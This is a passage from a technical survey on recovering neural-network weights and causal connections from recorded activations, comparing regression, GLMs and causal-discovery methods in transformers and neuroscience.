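Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on the opposite version of the statement, and measured how much 81 downstream units contributed at each step. The contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas units that respond only to a large disruption would have stayed flat up to some threshold. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the contributions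 at the steps in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons.

The steps also show why ablation results are hard to compare. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false version. On a scale where the true value is +1 and the false value is −1, setting the neuron to zero puts it at −2, well past the opposite answer. If the activations are 3 and 2.5, zero is at −11. The same operation can therefore be a far more extreme change on one prompt than on another. Replacing the activation with an average, or with its value on a random prompt, has the same problem to varying degrees.

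Ahmad and colleagues then compared the slopes with the weights. For each downstream unit, they calculated how closely the core neuron's output weights aligned with the unit's input weights, relative to 2,000 random directions. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, so connections with strong virtual weights also tend to be strong when measured by intervention. But the alignment predicts neither the sign of the slope nor its exact size, and the result comes from a single task. The alignment also correlated about as well with each unit's overall contribution in the intact model as with the slope, so it is unclear how much of the correlation is specific to the connection with the core neuron.

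## When regression on activations returns the weights

Of the measures of influence in the previous section, the weight is the easiest to recover from recordings. Before applying its activation function, a unit with d inputs in a fully connected layer computes

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b

where h₁ to h_d are the activations of the previous layer, w₁ to w_d are the unit's weights and b is its bias. If the recording contains z and every h, each sample gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 samples determine all the weights and the bias exactly. Nobody has to change anything in the network.

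The equations must be independent, meaning that no input equals a weighted sum of the other inputs plus a constant across all the samples. Inputs that are nearly copies of each other can meet this condition, but they magnify rounding errors.

Suppose that a unit computes z = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, and that an analyst who does not know these numbers records three samples:

| h₁ | h₂ | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
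| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | w₁ + w₂ + b = 1.5 |

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives w₁ = 2. Subtracting the first from the third gives w₂ = −1, and b is then 0.5.

Detecting a typical synapse took hours of recorded spikes because the analyst had to average out the randomness of firing. Here there is no such randomness, so a unit with d inputs needs only d + 1 independent samples. For 3,072 inputs, that is 3,073 samples, or a few pages of text in a language model. At least one extra sample is worth recording, because d + 1 independent equations always have a solution, even when the formula is wrong. If the extra sample does not fit that solution, an input is missing or the formula is wrong.

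The same calculation works for a whole layer at once. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) shows that someone who obtains enough activation vectors can solve for the weights of a transformer's linear layers in this way.

### Why correlation gives a different answer

The covariance of each input with z follows from the same equation:

Cov(h, z) = Cov(h) · w

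Here Cov(h) is the table of covariances among the inputs, and w is the list of weights. The covariance of input i with z is therefore the sum, over all inputs j, of the weight of j times the covariance of i with j. Because z is an exact sum, the formula holds exactly in any recording, however short.

Add to the example a third input, h₃, with no connection to the unit. Let all three inputs have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between h₁ and h₂, 0.5 between h₁ and h₃, and 0 between h₂ and h₃. The covariance of h₂ with z is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the others follow in the same way:

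| Input | Weight | Covariance with z |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 1.2 |
| h₂ | −1 | 0.6 |
| h₃ | 0 | 1.0 |

An analyst who relied on correlation would report a connection from h₃ to z, though none exists, rank it above the real one from h₂, and mistake the inhibition from h₂ for excitation. Regression corrects for the correlations among the units by multiplying by the inverse of their covariance matrix, w = Cov(h)⁻¹ · Cov(h, z), which returns the weights 2, −1 and 0.

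Researchers who decode brain recordings often want to go in the opposite direction. They train a linear decoder to identify a stimulus from many sensors, and then ask which sensors carry the signal. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) recommends multiplying the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data, which is the formula above. The weights alone would be misleading because, as *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains, they depend largely on the distractors that the decoder has to cancel. A sensor that carries only a distractor may therefore have a large weight.

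*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) draws the same distinction for concepts inside AI models, and notes that the two directions coincide only when the covariance is isotropic, meaning that the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Mapping direct dependencies requires the weights, because covariances only show where a signal is present.

### When only the output is visible

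A recording may contain only the unit's output. If the unit in the example is a ReLU, the second sample is 0 instead of −0.5, and the three equations now give weights of 1.5 and −1 and a bias of 1. This solution fits all three samples exactly, but it is wrong. For the inputs (2, 1), it predicts an output of 3, while the unit outputs 3.5.

Using only samples in which the unit is active solves this problem, because its output then equals z. The inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) give outputs of 2.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The difference between the last two gives w₁ = 2, the difference between the first two gives w₂ = −1, and b is again 0.5.

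Selecting samples by their outcome normally biases a regression, but not here, because every active sample satisfies the equation exactly. Suppose instead that the unit added random noise of +1 or −1, with equal probability, before the ReLU. When the rest of the sum is 0, the unit is active only if the noise is +1, so the active samples average 1 instead of 0. When the rest of the sum is 3, they correctly average 3. A line fitted to the active samples would therefore be too flat. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) treats noisy ReLU units as a case of censored regression, which has to model the noise.

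One could also fit the ReLU formula to all the samples by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that this is much harder for a unit with a bias than for one without, and that it can fail. For example, if the starting weights leave the fitted unit at zero on every sample, small changes to the weights don't affect the error, so gradient descent never updates them. Solving the equations from active samples avoids this problem.

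Units that are rarely active need more data. If a unit has 3,072 inputs and is active on 1% of tokens, collecting 3,073 active samples takes about 307,000 tokens.

The active samples must also vary enough. In the previous section, neuron A fired only in French text and neuron B only in code, with a virtual weight of 3 between them. The regression cannot recover this weight. All of B's active samples come from code, where A is always zero, so any weight from A fits them equally well. The French samples show only that the weight is at most 8, because B stayed silent when A was 1 and the other units brought B's sum to −8. If we recorded only whether each unit was active, every sample would give an inequality like this one.

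If a ReLU unit is never active, its activations show only that its total input was never positive, so its incoming weights remain undetermined. Its outgoing weights are also undetermined, because its activation never changes. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. Some of them may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in that text.

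GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, uses a smoother activation function called GELU. Its output is z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. As z falls below zero, the output drops to a minimum of about −0.17 and then rises back towards zero. Andoorveedu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Tempo*, place the minimum at z ≈ −0.75 and point out that you can recover z from the output if you know which side of the minimum z was on.

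Positive outputs come only from positive z, so the analyst can convert them to z and solve the equations as before. A negative output can come from two values of z. In the example, z = −0.5 and z ≈ −1.05 both give an output of −0.154. A GELU unit that is never positive therefore still carries some information, unlike a silent ReLU unit, but the analyst has to work out which value of z produced each output. When z is far below zero, the output is also too close to zero to be useful.

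Recording z avoids all of these complications. Every sample is then usable for every unit in the layer, whereas with outputs alone each unit has its own set of usable samples.

### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the units' activations feed back into the network at the next step. If h(t) is the list of activations at step t and u(t) is the outside input, then

h(t + 1) = φ(A · h(t) + B · u(t))

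where A holds the weights between units, B holds the weights from the input, and φ is the activation function. As in a brain, time takes the place of layer order, so the analyst regresses each activation at step t + 1 on all the activations and inputs at step t.

Oymak (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Learns State Equations with Nonlinear Activations*, proves that gradient descent can recover A and B from a single run. With n units and p inputs, each unit has n + p unknown weights. Each step gives one equation per unit, so the run must have at least about n + p steps. Oymak's guarantee requires some multiple of this number.

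The proof assumes a stable network with at least as many random Gaussian inputs as units. These inputs keep the activations varying in every direction, so the equations stay independent. The slope of the activation function must also never fall to zero. This admits the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero, but excludes the ordinary ReLU. The method also worked with ReLU units in Oymak's simulations, however.

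The guarantee requires many more steps as the leaky ReLU's slope for negative sums approaches zero, but this is due to the fitting method. A leaky ReLU is one-to-one, so an analyst who knows its slope can convert every activation back to its sum and solve linear equations for the weights.

The recording must include every step. Suppose unit 1 feeds unit 2 with a weight of 0.5, unit 2 feeds unit 3 with a weight of 0.5, and the units are linear with no other connections between them. If the analyst records only every second step, unit 3 depends on unit 1 with a weight of 0.25, and neither real connection appears.

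### A neuron in GPT-2 Small

In a transformer, a neuron reads the residual stream instead of the previous layer's neurons. The stream includes the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the start) as well as the outputs of earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, and its stream consists of 768 numbers (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*). So 11 × 3,072 = 33,792 neurons in earlier layers feed the stream that a neuron in the last layer reads.

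The model also normalises the stream before the neuron reads it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula as

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the mean of the stream's 768 numbers for that token, σ is (almost exactly) their standard deviation, and γ and β are constants from training. An analyst can fold γ, β and the subtraction of the mean into the neighbouring weights. The division by σ has to stay, because σ changes from token to token. An earlier neuron with an activation of 1 and a virtual weight of 3 adds 1.5 to the later neuron's sum when σ is 2, but only 0.75 when σ is 4.

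If aⱼ is the activation of earlier neuron j and Vⱼ is its virtual weight, the last-layer neuron computes

z = (Σⱼ Vⱼ·aⱼ + attention terms + embedding terms + c) / σ + b

where c collects the constants that earlier layers add to the stream. Dividing each recorded value by σ makes this a linear regression. For exact recovery, the recording must contain the following for each token:

- The activations of all 33,792 earlier neurons.
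- The outputs of the 144 attention heads, including the 12 in the last layer, which act before that layer's neurons. Each head produces 64 numbers before its output weights spread them over the stream, making 9,216 in total.
- The embedding, including the part that encodes the token's position, which is 768 numbers.
- The value of σ at the point where the last layer's neurons read the stream.
- The neuron's own z, or its output, subject to the limits of GELU.

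The regression has to determine 43,776 weights and two constants, so it needs at least 43,778 tokens of varied text. That amount is feasible, since Gurnee and colleagues computed correlations between neurons over 100 million tokens. But the regression must include every item on the list, because leaving one out could bias the remaining weights.

Recording the stream as well makes the problem much smaller, because the neuron has only 768 input weights. All of its virtual weights follow from these and the earlier neurons' output weights. Regressing z on the normalised stream returns the input weights from as few as 768 tokens, but only up to a constant added to all of them. This constant has no effect because the normalised numbers sum to zero before the model applies γ and β. Gurnee and colleagues fix it by subtracting each neuron's average input weight from all of its input weights.

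A layer's output is a linear function of its neurons' activations, so a second regression of the layer's 768 outputs on its 3,072 activations returns the output weights from 3,073 tokens. Multiplying the weights from the two regressions gives the same virtual weights as the large regression but needs less than a tenth as much text.

For an attention head, the analyst also needs to record the proportions in which the head averages information from several tokens. The model recalculates these proportions for each text, so no fixed set of weights describes how the head's output depends on earlier activations. Elhage and colleagues show that the output is linear in the stream once the proportions are fixed. The analyst can therefore average the normalised stream in the recorded proportions and regress the head's output on the result. This returns the product of the matrices with which the head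 reads and writes information, but not each matrix separately.

Even exact virtual weights are not enough to predict the effect of removing a unit, because removing it also changes σ, which rescales the rest of the sum. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for the direct effect of attention heads on GPT-2 Small's score for the correct next token. Predictions that kept σ at its recorded value were off by 49% of the average size of the effect. They then retrained GPT-2 models of all four sizes to use a constant in place of σ, which raised the loss of the largest by only about 0.03. In GPT-2 Small, the error fell to zero. A regression on one of these retrained models would not need σ, though they are not exact copies of the originals.

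### What the analyst must know already

These regressions depend on knowledge of the network's design as well as on its activations. The samples from the unit with z = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 also satisfy

h₁ = 0.5z + 0.5h₂ − 0.25

If we read this equation as a wiring diagram, z and h₂ excite h₁. Both this equation and the true one fit every sample exactly, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The analyst rejects this one only because h₁ is in an earlier layer than z.

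*Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings* (2024) explains that when the causal order of the variables is known, the connections can be found by regressing each variable on the ones before it. This is manageable even with far more variables than samples, whereas the problem is much harder if the order is unknown. Knowing the order also lets us exclude later units from the regression, which could create false links if included because they are common effects.

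The data can, however, test the functional form. The sample (2, 1) showed that treating a ReLU unit as linear was a mistake. An analyst could try several activation functions and keep the one that fits every sample exactly. Neuroscientists can't use this test, because no formula predicts a noisy neuron's activity exactly.

But the analyst still has to choose the right formula. Many recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums, and a linear regression on their outputs returns neither set of weights. A normalisation step unknown to the analyst would also distort the fit. A linear regression can only approximate the dependency between sparse autoencoder features on either side of a layer of neurons.

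An auditor given a table of activations with no information about the layers would therefore be in a much weaker position than these results suggest.

### Recovering weights from chosen inputs

Computer security researchers have studied a related problem, in which an attacker cannot see the hidden activations but can choose the network's inputs and observe its outputs. In a ReLU network, the output changes linearly with the input until a hidden unit switches on or off, which changes the slope. The attacker can use the locations of these slope changes to infer information about the hidden units' weights. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) reports that one such attack was 220 times more accurate than an earlier method and used 100 times fewer queries.

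*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovering weights from a network's outputs is harder than regression on recorded activations, even when the network returns exact numbers. The outputs also lack some information about the weights. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the outputs unchanged. So does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (2018) therefore recovers the weights only up to the order of the hidden units. A recording of the hidden units' activations determines their order and scale, because each column belongs to a particular unit and shows its scale.

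A reconstructed network can also make the right predictions with the wrong weights, as Biswas and colleagues stress. Their copies of two small networks agreed with the originals on at least 98.9% of new inputs. For two networks that classify images, agreement was only 56% and 58%. These experiments used hidden activations and the true weights at some stages, which a real attacker would not have. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the efficient attacks work only on fairly small or simple networks that calculate with high precision, typically 64 bits per number.

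Choosing the inputs does help with units that are rarely active. In *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) consider a single ReLU with d inputs that is active on a fraction p of random samples. Learning its weights takes on the order of d/p random samples. A learner that can choose the inputs needs only about 1/p + d, because after finding one active sample it can look for others nearby. For the unit with 3,072 inputs that is active 1% of the time, this reduces about 307,000 samples to about 3,200, ignoring constant factors. Choosing from an existing collection of samples does not give the same reduction unless the collection is enormous.

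An analyst who records activations can also choose the text, without changing the network. A program with comments in French might activate both A and B and so reveal the weight between them. But text controls internal activations only indirectly, and there may be no text that produces the combination the analyst needs.

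## Networks without noise and without spike timing

Solving for the weights from exact activations needs no noise, but neuroscientists depend on it. Let a stimulus s drive two neurons, A and B, and let A also excite B:

A = s + e_A

B = s + 0.5A + e_B

Here s, e_A and e_B are independent with variance 1, and e_A is noise private to A. Across varied stimuli, regressing B on A gives a slope of 1, twice the true value of 0.5, because the stimulus drives both neurons. If the experimenter repeats one stimulus many times, s stays fixed, A varies only because of e_A, and the slope is 0.5. Without e_A, the slope across stimuli would be 1.5, and A would not vary across repeats, so the slope could not be calculated from them.

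Physicists found a similar dependence on noise in networks of coupled oscillators. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Noise bridges dynamical correlation and topology in coupled oscillator networks*, derive the relation

K·R + R·Kᵀ = D

where K describes the connections and each unit's own dynamics, R holds the covariances of the units' fluctuations, and D those of the noise. In a stable network without noise, D and R are both zero, and the equation holds for any K. With independent noise in every unit, Ren and colleagues recovered at least 92% of the links in their simulated networks and wrongly reported at most 0.4% of the absent ones.

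Those links worked equally in both directions. Covariances measured at a single moment cannot determine a network of one-way links, because their matrix R is symmetric and has only about half as many distinct entries as there are possible connections. *Solving the inverse problem of noise-driven dynamic networks* (2014) adds a second correlation matrix and recovers both the interactions and the noise covariances from the recorded activity.

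### Repeated films in the retina

The GLM that Pillow and colleagues fitted to the macaque retina estimated stimulus filters and couplings together. Ferrari, Deny and colleagues (2018), in *Separating intrinsic interactions from extrinsic correlations in a network of sensory neurons*, argue that this can mix up the two. No stimulus model is perfect, and where it falls short, the fit can use a neighbour's spikes as a substitute for the stimulus. They fitted such a GLM to the responses of 25 cells in a rat retina to a film of moving bars. It matched the total covariances between cells reasonably well but the noise covariances poorly. The couplings also improved the predicted average response of nearly every cell, which they had not done in Pillow and colleagues' experiment with a flickering random pattern.

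Their alternative uses a film that they showed 54 times. Let nᵢ(t) be the spike count of cell i in one time bin on one repeat, mᵢ(t) the average of that count over the repeats, and m̄ᵢ the average over the whole film. The covariance between cells i and j at lag τ is then the sum of two parts:

stimulus covariance = average of (mᵢ(t) − m̄ᵢ) · (mⱼ(t + τ) − m̄ⱼ)

noise covariance = average of (nᵢ(t) − mᵢ(t)) · (nⱼ(t + τ) − mⱼ(t + τ))

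The noise covariance is Brody's corrected correlogram, up to a constant factor. The model has a free parameter for every cell in every time bin, so it reproduces the averages mᵢ(t) exactly, without any theory of how the cells respond to the film. The couplings therefore account only for the noise covariance. Couplings that Ferrari and colleagues inferred from responses to a flickering checkerboard also predicted the noise covariances under the moving bars.

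Mahuas, Isacchini and colleagues (2020), in *A new inference approach for training shallow and deep generalized linear models*, applied the same idea to a GLM with coupling filters. They inferred the couplings from a repeated film and the stimulus filters from a film without repeats, then combined the two. On the moving bars, the ordinary joint fit scored 0.55 at predicting noise correlations, where 1 is perfect, and the two-step fit scored 0.91. On the checkerboard, which causes little stimulus correlation between cells, the scores were 0.94 and 0.95.

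The methods differed most when Mahuas and colleagues used couplings from the bars to predict responses to the checkerboard. The two-step couplings still scored 0.84. With the ordinary couplings, the simulated cells excited one another into runaway activity 93% of the time, so the researchers could not calculate a score. *Time-dependent maximum entropy model for populations of retinal ganglion cells* (2022) also found couplings that held across two very different stimuli, this time in two types of cell.

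A coupling that persists when the film changes probably reflects the retina rather than the film, but it need not be a connection. Retinal ganglion cells have no synapses onto one another. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that the couplings reflect either direct electrical contacts or shared noise from common upstream cells.

### Identical repeats

A trained artificial network normally computes the same activations whenever it receives the same input, apart from small rounding differences. The corrected correlogram is therefore zero for every pair of units at every lag.

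For example, suppose unit A has activations 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, and unit B has activations 2, 4 and 6. The raw correlogram at zero lag is the sum of their products within a run, 2 + 8 + 18 = 28. The shift predictor is also 28, because every run is the same. Subtracting it gives a corrected value of 0, whether A drives B with a weight of 2 or a third unit drives both.

In a network without noise, all correlation between units is stimulus correlation, which the retinal methods set aside. Regression can still use it, because different inputs change the units' activations in different combinations, and this variation doesn't have to be random for regression to work.

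### Tests that delete real connections

Many methods for inferring causes from passive data test for conditional independence. A standard one, the PC algorithm, removes the link between two variables if it finds any set of other variables that makes them independent. It assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects the wiring. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that exact relations between variables always violate this assumption.

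Consider a chain from A through C to B, with C = 2A and B = C plus noise. Among samples with A = 1, C is always 2, so it cannot vary with B. C and B therefore look independent given A, and the algorithm deletes the real link between them. It also correctly deletes the link between A and B, which are independent given C. B ends up with no links, as *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows for the same kind of chain. If B is also an exact function of C, such as 3C, the value of any one unit determines the other two, and every pair looks independent given the third.

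The same problem arises with many inputs. In a standard network, fixing all the units in one layer fixes every unit in the next, so the units in that next layer look independent of the units they feed. Knowing the order of the layers helps, because the analyst can then test the link from C to B by fixing the other units in C's layer but not A, which is in an earlier layer.

That solution is not available when A might also influence B directly, as earlier neurons in a transformer can through the residual stream. Regression on both A and C then fails if C = 2A, because many combinations of weights fit equally well. But it can succeed if C is a curved or bent function of A. In the earlier three-neuron example,

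M = ReLU(2A − 1)

B = ReLU(3A − 2M + 1)

M is completely determined by A, so a test of whether M and B are independent given A would delete the link between them. Yet three samples are enough to recover the weights:

| A | M | B | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | b = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5w_A + b = 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | w_A + w_M + b = 2 |

The solution is w_A = 3, w_M = −2 and b = 1. Regression can distinguish the effects of M and A because the bend in the ReLU stops M from being a linear function of A, much as private noise would in a neuron. If the recording contained only samples with A between 0.5 and 1, M would equal 2A − 1 and B would equal 3 − A. A direct weight of −1 from A, with no connection from M, would then fit as well as the true weights. Regression succeeds on the full range because it relies on the assumption that B's inputs combine additively, which a general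 independence test does not require.

Li, Dai and colleagues propose a different solution, an exact search that scores each possible wiring diagram by its fit minus a penalty for each link. The search is reliable only if the true diagram is essentially the sparsest one that fits. This condition fails in the chain with C = 2A, because a diagram in which A drives both C and B fits as well as the true one and has the same number of links.

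Exact search is also feasible only for small networks. Li, Dai and colleagues save time by restricting it to the variables in exact relations and their neighbours, but this would save little in an artificial network, where every hidden unit is an exact function of the input. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) notes that several earlier methods for data with exact relations also narrow the wiring only to a class of equivalent diagrams and do not allow for unrecorded common causes.

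Success on simulated neurons can therefore depend on noise in the simulation. In *Neuro-PC* (2020), Biswas and Shlizerman adapted the PC algorithm to neural recordings by treating each neuron's activity at successive time steps as separate variables. They tested it on simulated neurons with continuous firing rates. The only randomness was in the input currents, but each neuron received its own random current, which supplied the private variation that the algorithm's independence tests need.

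### On/off recordings and the logistic fit

Suppose an analyst records only whether each unit is on or off, as with spikes, and a unit is on whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. A logistic GLM has no finite best fit to such data, even though it seems suited to them.

The unit from the previous section has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. It is on for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), where its sum is positive, and off for (0, 1). With the true weights, the logistic model gives these four outcomes a log-likelihood of −1.23. Doubling the weights and the bias raises it to −0.68, and multiplying them by ten raises it to −0.01. Scaling them up further always improves the fit, because it brings the predicted probabilities closer to the 0s and 1s in the recording, but the log-likelihood never reaches its limit of zero.

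This happens whenever a linear boundary completely separates the two outcomes, as *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) explains. In a short recording of a noisy neuron, the separation may occur by chance, and more data would remove it. The outcomes of a deterministic threshold unit are always separated, because the unit's own weights define the boundary.

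Software usually returns finite weights anyway. In *The problem of perfect predictors in statistical spike train models*, Farhoodi and Eden (2021) fitted a GLM to a rat cortical neuron and found 31 predictors whose best coefficients were infinite. Of these, 20 described the pause after the neuron's own spikes. The reported coefficients depended on when the algorithm stopped, and the usual calculation of their uncertainty was unreliable. Farhoodi and Eden recommend several remedies, including a penalty on large coefficients. A penalty would make a deterministic unit's weights finite, but their overall size would depend on the penalty, not the unit.

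The ratios between the weights are more informative. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that the weights grow without limit during fitting, while their ratios converge very slowly to those of the boundary farthest from the nearest samples. For the four samples above, that boundary is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 = 0. The fit would therefore give the two inputs equal and opposite weights, although the first input's true effect is twice as strong. Samples closer to the true boundary would correct this.

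Even unlimited data may not determine the ratios between weights if the inputs take only two values. In *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements*, Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012) give the example of a unit without a bias whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Weights of 1 and 1/2 produce the same outputs as weights of 1 and −1/2, because the first input always outweighs the second. An analyst therefore could not tell whether the second connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Ai and colleagues show that the weights can be recovered approximately, up to their overall size, when no single weight dominates.

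Noise can make the size of a unit's weights recoverable. If uniformly random amounts between −1 and 1 are added to a sum of 0.5 before the threshold, the unit is on 75% of the time. With doubled weights and bias, the sum would be 1 and the unit would always be on. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) proves this for random noise added before the threshold. Noise inside a neuron has the same effect, but an analyst who does not know how large that noise is can express the weights only relative to it.

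Recording the activations themselves also solves the problem, because the analyst can convert them back to sums and solve for the weights as before.

### Layers, steps and tokens instead of milliseconds

The order of the layers, or of the time steps in a recurrent network, replaces the millisecond lag between spikes as a guide to the direction of influence. In a language model that reads from left to right, a unit can receive influence only from earlier layers, at its own token or at earlier tokens.

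A lag in tokens is much less informative than a synaptic delay. Attention can carry information from any earlier token in a single step, so a direct influence might appear at a lag of 1 token or 500. This leaves no characteristic lag at which to look for a narrow peak, and so no obvious window for jitter correction.

Properties of text such as its language also persist across many tokens, which correlates units across tokens even when they do not affect each other. If A and B both respond to French, A's activation on one token in a corpus of texts in different languages predicts B's activation fifty tokens later. One token can affect another only through attention, and if A and B are neurons in the same layer, A's output reaches attention only in later layers. A therefore cannot influence B at any token while the model processes a fixed text, and any lagged correlation between them must come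 from the text or from earlier layers.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured such correlations by averaging, for each lag, the product of a whole layer's activations at two tokens that far apart. They first trained a small transformer on artificial 32-token sentences, generated from a tree of hidden variables that each governed a block of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. In the fourth layer, the correlation fell in steps after lags of 1, 3 and 7 tokens, where successive blocks ended. Persistent representations of the hidden variables accounted for 55% to 95% of the correlation.

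In five open language models processing ordinary text, the correlations generally grew from early to late layers, as did the number of consecutive tokens for which a typical sparse autoencoder feature stayed active. Features that are active more often have longer runs by chance, so Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens' positions within each text. Shuffling largely removed the growth in run length, so frequency alone did not explain it. The correlation that remained after shuffling came from the average content of each text, which an analyst can remove by subtracting each text's mean activation. Topics that last for only part of a text would still cause correlations between units after this subtraction.

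Cagnetta and Acevedo then removed features from the activations at the earlier tokens and recalculated the correlations. Removing one persistent feature lowered the correlations by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the text, while removing an active but short-lived feature lowered them by less than 1%. This shows which features contribute to the correlations, but it does not measure influence between tokens, because the activations at the later token did not change. Cagnetta and Acevedo leave open whether layers with longer correlations also carry the effects of a disturbance further.

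This shared content could confound a regression that predicts B's activation from A's activation at earlier tokens. The exact regressions in the previous section avoid this problem by including all of B's inputs at the same token as B.

### Which sources of variation are interventions

An analyst could try to give an artificial network the variation that neurons have naturally. Some methods change how the hidden units compute their activations, and so intervene on the network, while others change only its input.

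| Source of variation | Private to each hidden unit? | Intervention on hidden units? |
|---|---|---|
| Different texts, or noise in the input | No | No |
| Random choice of the next token | No | No |
| Dropout during ordinary training | Yes | No |
| Dropout that the analyst switches on | Yes | Yes |
| Noise that the analyst adds to hidden units | Yes | Yes |

A language model usually picks each next token at random from the probabilities it calculates, so repeating a prompt can produce different activations and a nonzero corrected correlogram. But the randomness enters through the chosen token, which every unit receives as common input. If the model continues a prompt with "Paris" on half of the runs and "London" on the rest, two unconnected units that have an activation of 1 on "Paris" and 0 on "London" have a noise covariance of 0.25. For a fixed text, the activations don't vary. Noise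 in the input has the same limitation, because in the chain with C = 2A, C remains exactly twice A however noisy the input is.

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the others. A recording made during training with dropout therefore contains variation private to each unit that the analyst did not introduce. Because the units are chosen at random, comparing B's activation when A is dropped and when it is kept estimates the effect of removing A, averaged over the other random removals. But training keeps changing the weights, so the analyst can safely pool only samples recorded between one update and the next. Networks normally run without dropout after training, and switching it back on amounts to ablating units at random.

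Noise added directly to hidden units is the closest equivalent to the private noise of neurons. If C = 2A + e_C and B = 3C, then C varies even when A is fixed, and regressing B on C across samples with the same A gives the correct slope of 3. The noise has to be added to C, because noise added only to A would leave C exactly twice A.

An analyst who can add noise can also do a simpler experiment: run the same input twice, with a small change to A in one of the runs. Nothing else differs between the runs, so any change in B is due to A.

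## Common causes that were not recorded

A regression can condition only on units in the recording. In the retina, the noise correlations left after a repeated film could come from contacts between the recorded cells or from cells deeper in the tissue that nobody recorded. Statisticians call the error that a missing cause produces omitted-variable bias, and in linear regression it has an exact formula. Stevenson (2018), in *Omitted Variable Bias in GLMs of Neural Spiking Activity*, gives the general version with matrices. For one recorded input A and one omitted cause C, it becomes

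slope on A = β + γ · δ

where β is the true effect of A on B, γ is the effect of C on B, and δ is the slope from regressing C on A. In the three-unit example of a shared cause, β is 0, γ is 1 and δ is 1/2, so leaving out C produces the false slope of 0.5. The bias disappears if C has no effect on B, or if A carries no information about C that a straight line could pick up.

Private variation in A reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the private part of A has variance v, then δ = 1/(1 + v). With v = 9 the false slope is 0.1, and with v = 0 it is 1, because A is then a perfect proxy for C.

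Recording more units that C drives also helps. Suppose n recorded units each equal C plus private noise of variance 1, and none of them affects B. Regressing B on all of them gives each a false slope of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one unit and 0.01 for 99. A hidden cause that drives many of the recorded units therefore tends to produce many weak false links, which a threshold may remove, while one that drives only A and B produces a single strong one. A longer recording corrects neither error, because the estimates still converge to the wrong values.

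### Omitted causes in a GLM

There is no such formula for a GLM, and an unrecorded input C can bias the estimate of A's effect on B even when C is uncorrelated with A. Stevenson shows that in the exponential GLM, the estimate is unbiased if the change that C makes to B's firing rate is uncorrelated with the recorded inputs. That change can be correlated with A although C itself is not.

Suppose A has no effect on B, and an unrecorded input to B, C, is 0 when A is silent and +1 or −1 with equal probability when A fires. A and C are uncorrelated, so omitting C would not bias a linear model. But if C adds to the logarithm of B's rate, that rate is on average (e + 1/e)/2 = 1.54 times as high when A fires, and the GLM gives A a coupling of ln 1.54 = 0.43.

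If C is independent of A, it multiplies B's average rate by a constant, which the baseline absorbs. In the logistic GLM, however, an independent hidden cause shrinks the estimated coupling. Suppose A raises the log odds of a spike in B by 2, and the hidden cause adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. Averaged over the hidden cause, B fires with probability 0.5 without A and 0.74 with it, so the fitted coupling is only 1.05. This shrinkage weakens the estimates of real links but cannot create a false one, and it is small when spikes are rare, as they are in 1-millisecond bins.

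Stevenson also measured how much omissions matter in real recordings. For 90 neurons in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised monkey, a model that used only the direction of a moving pattern overestimated the neurons' modulation by direction. Adding the summed activity of the other neurons reduced the estimated modulation by 15% on average. This reduction nearly vanished when Stevenson shuffled the trials within each direction, which removes noise correlations.

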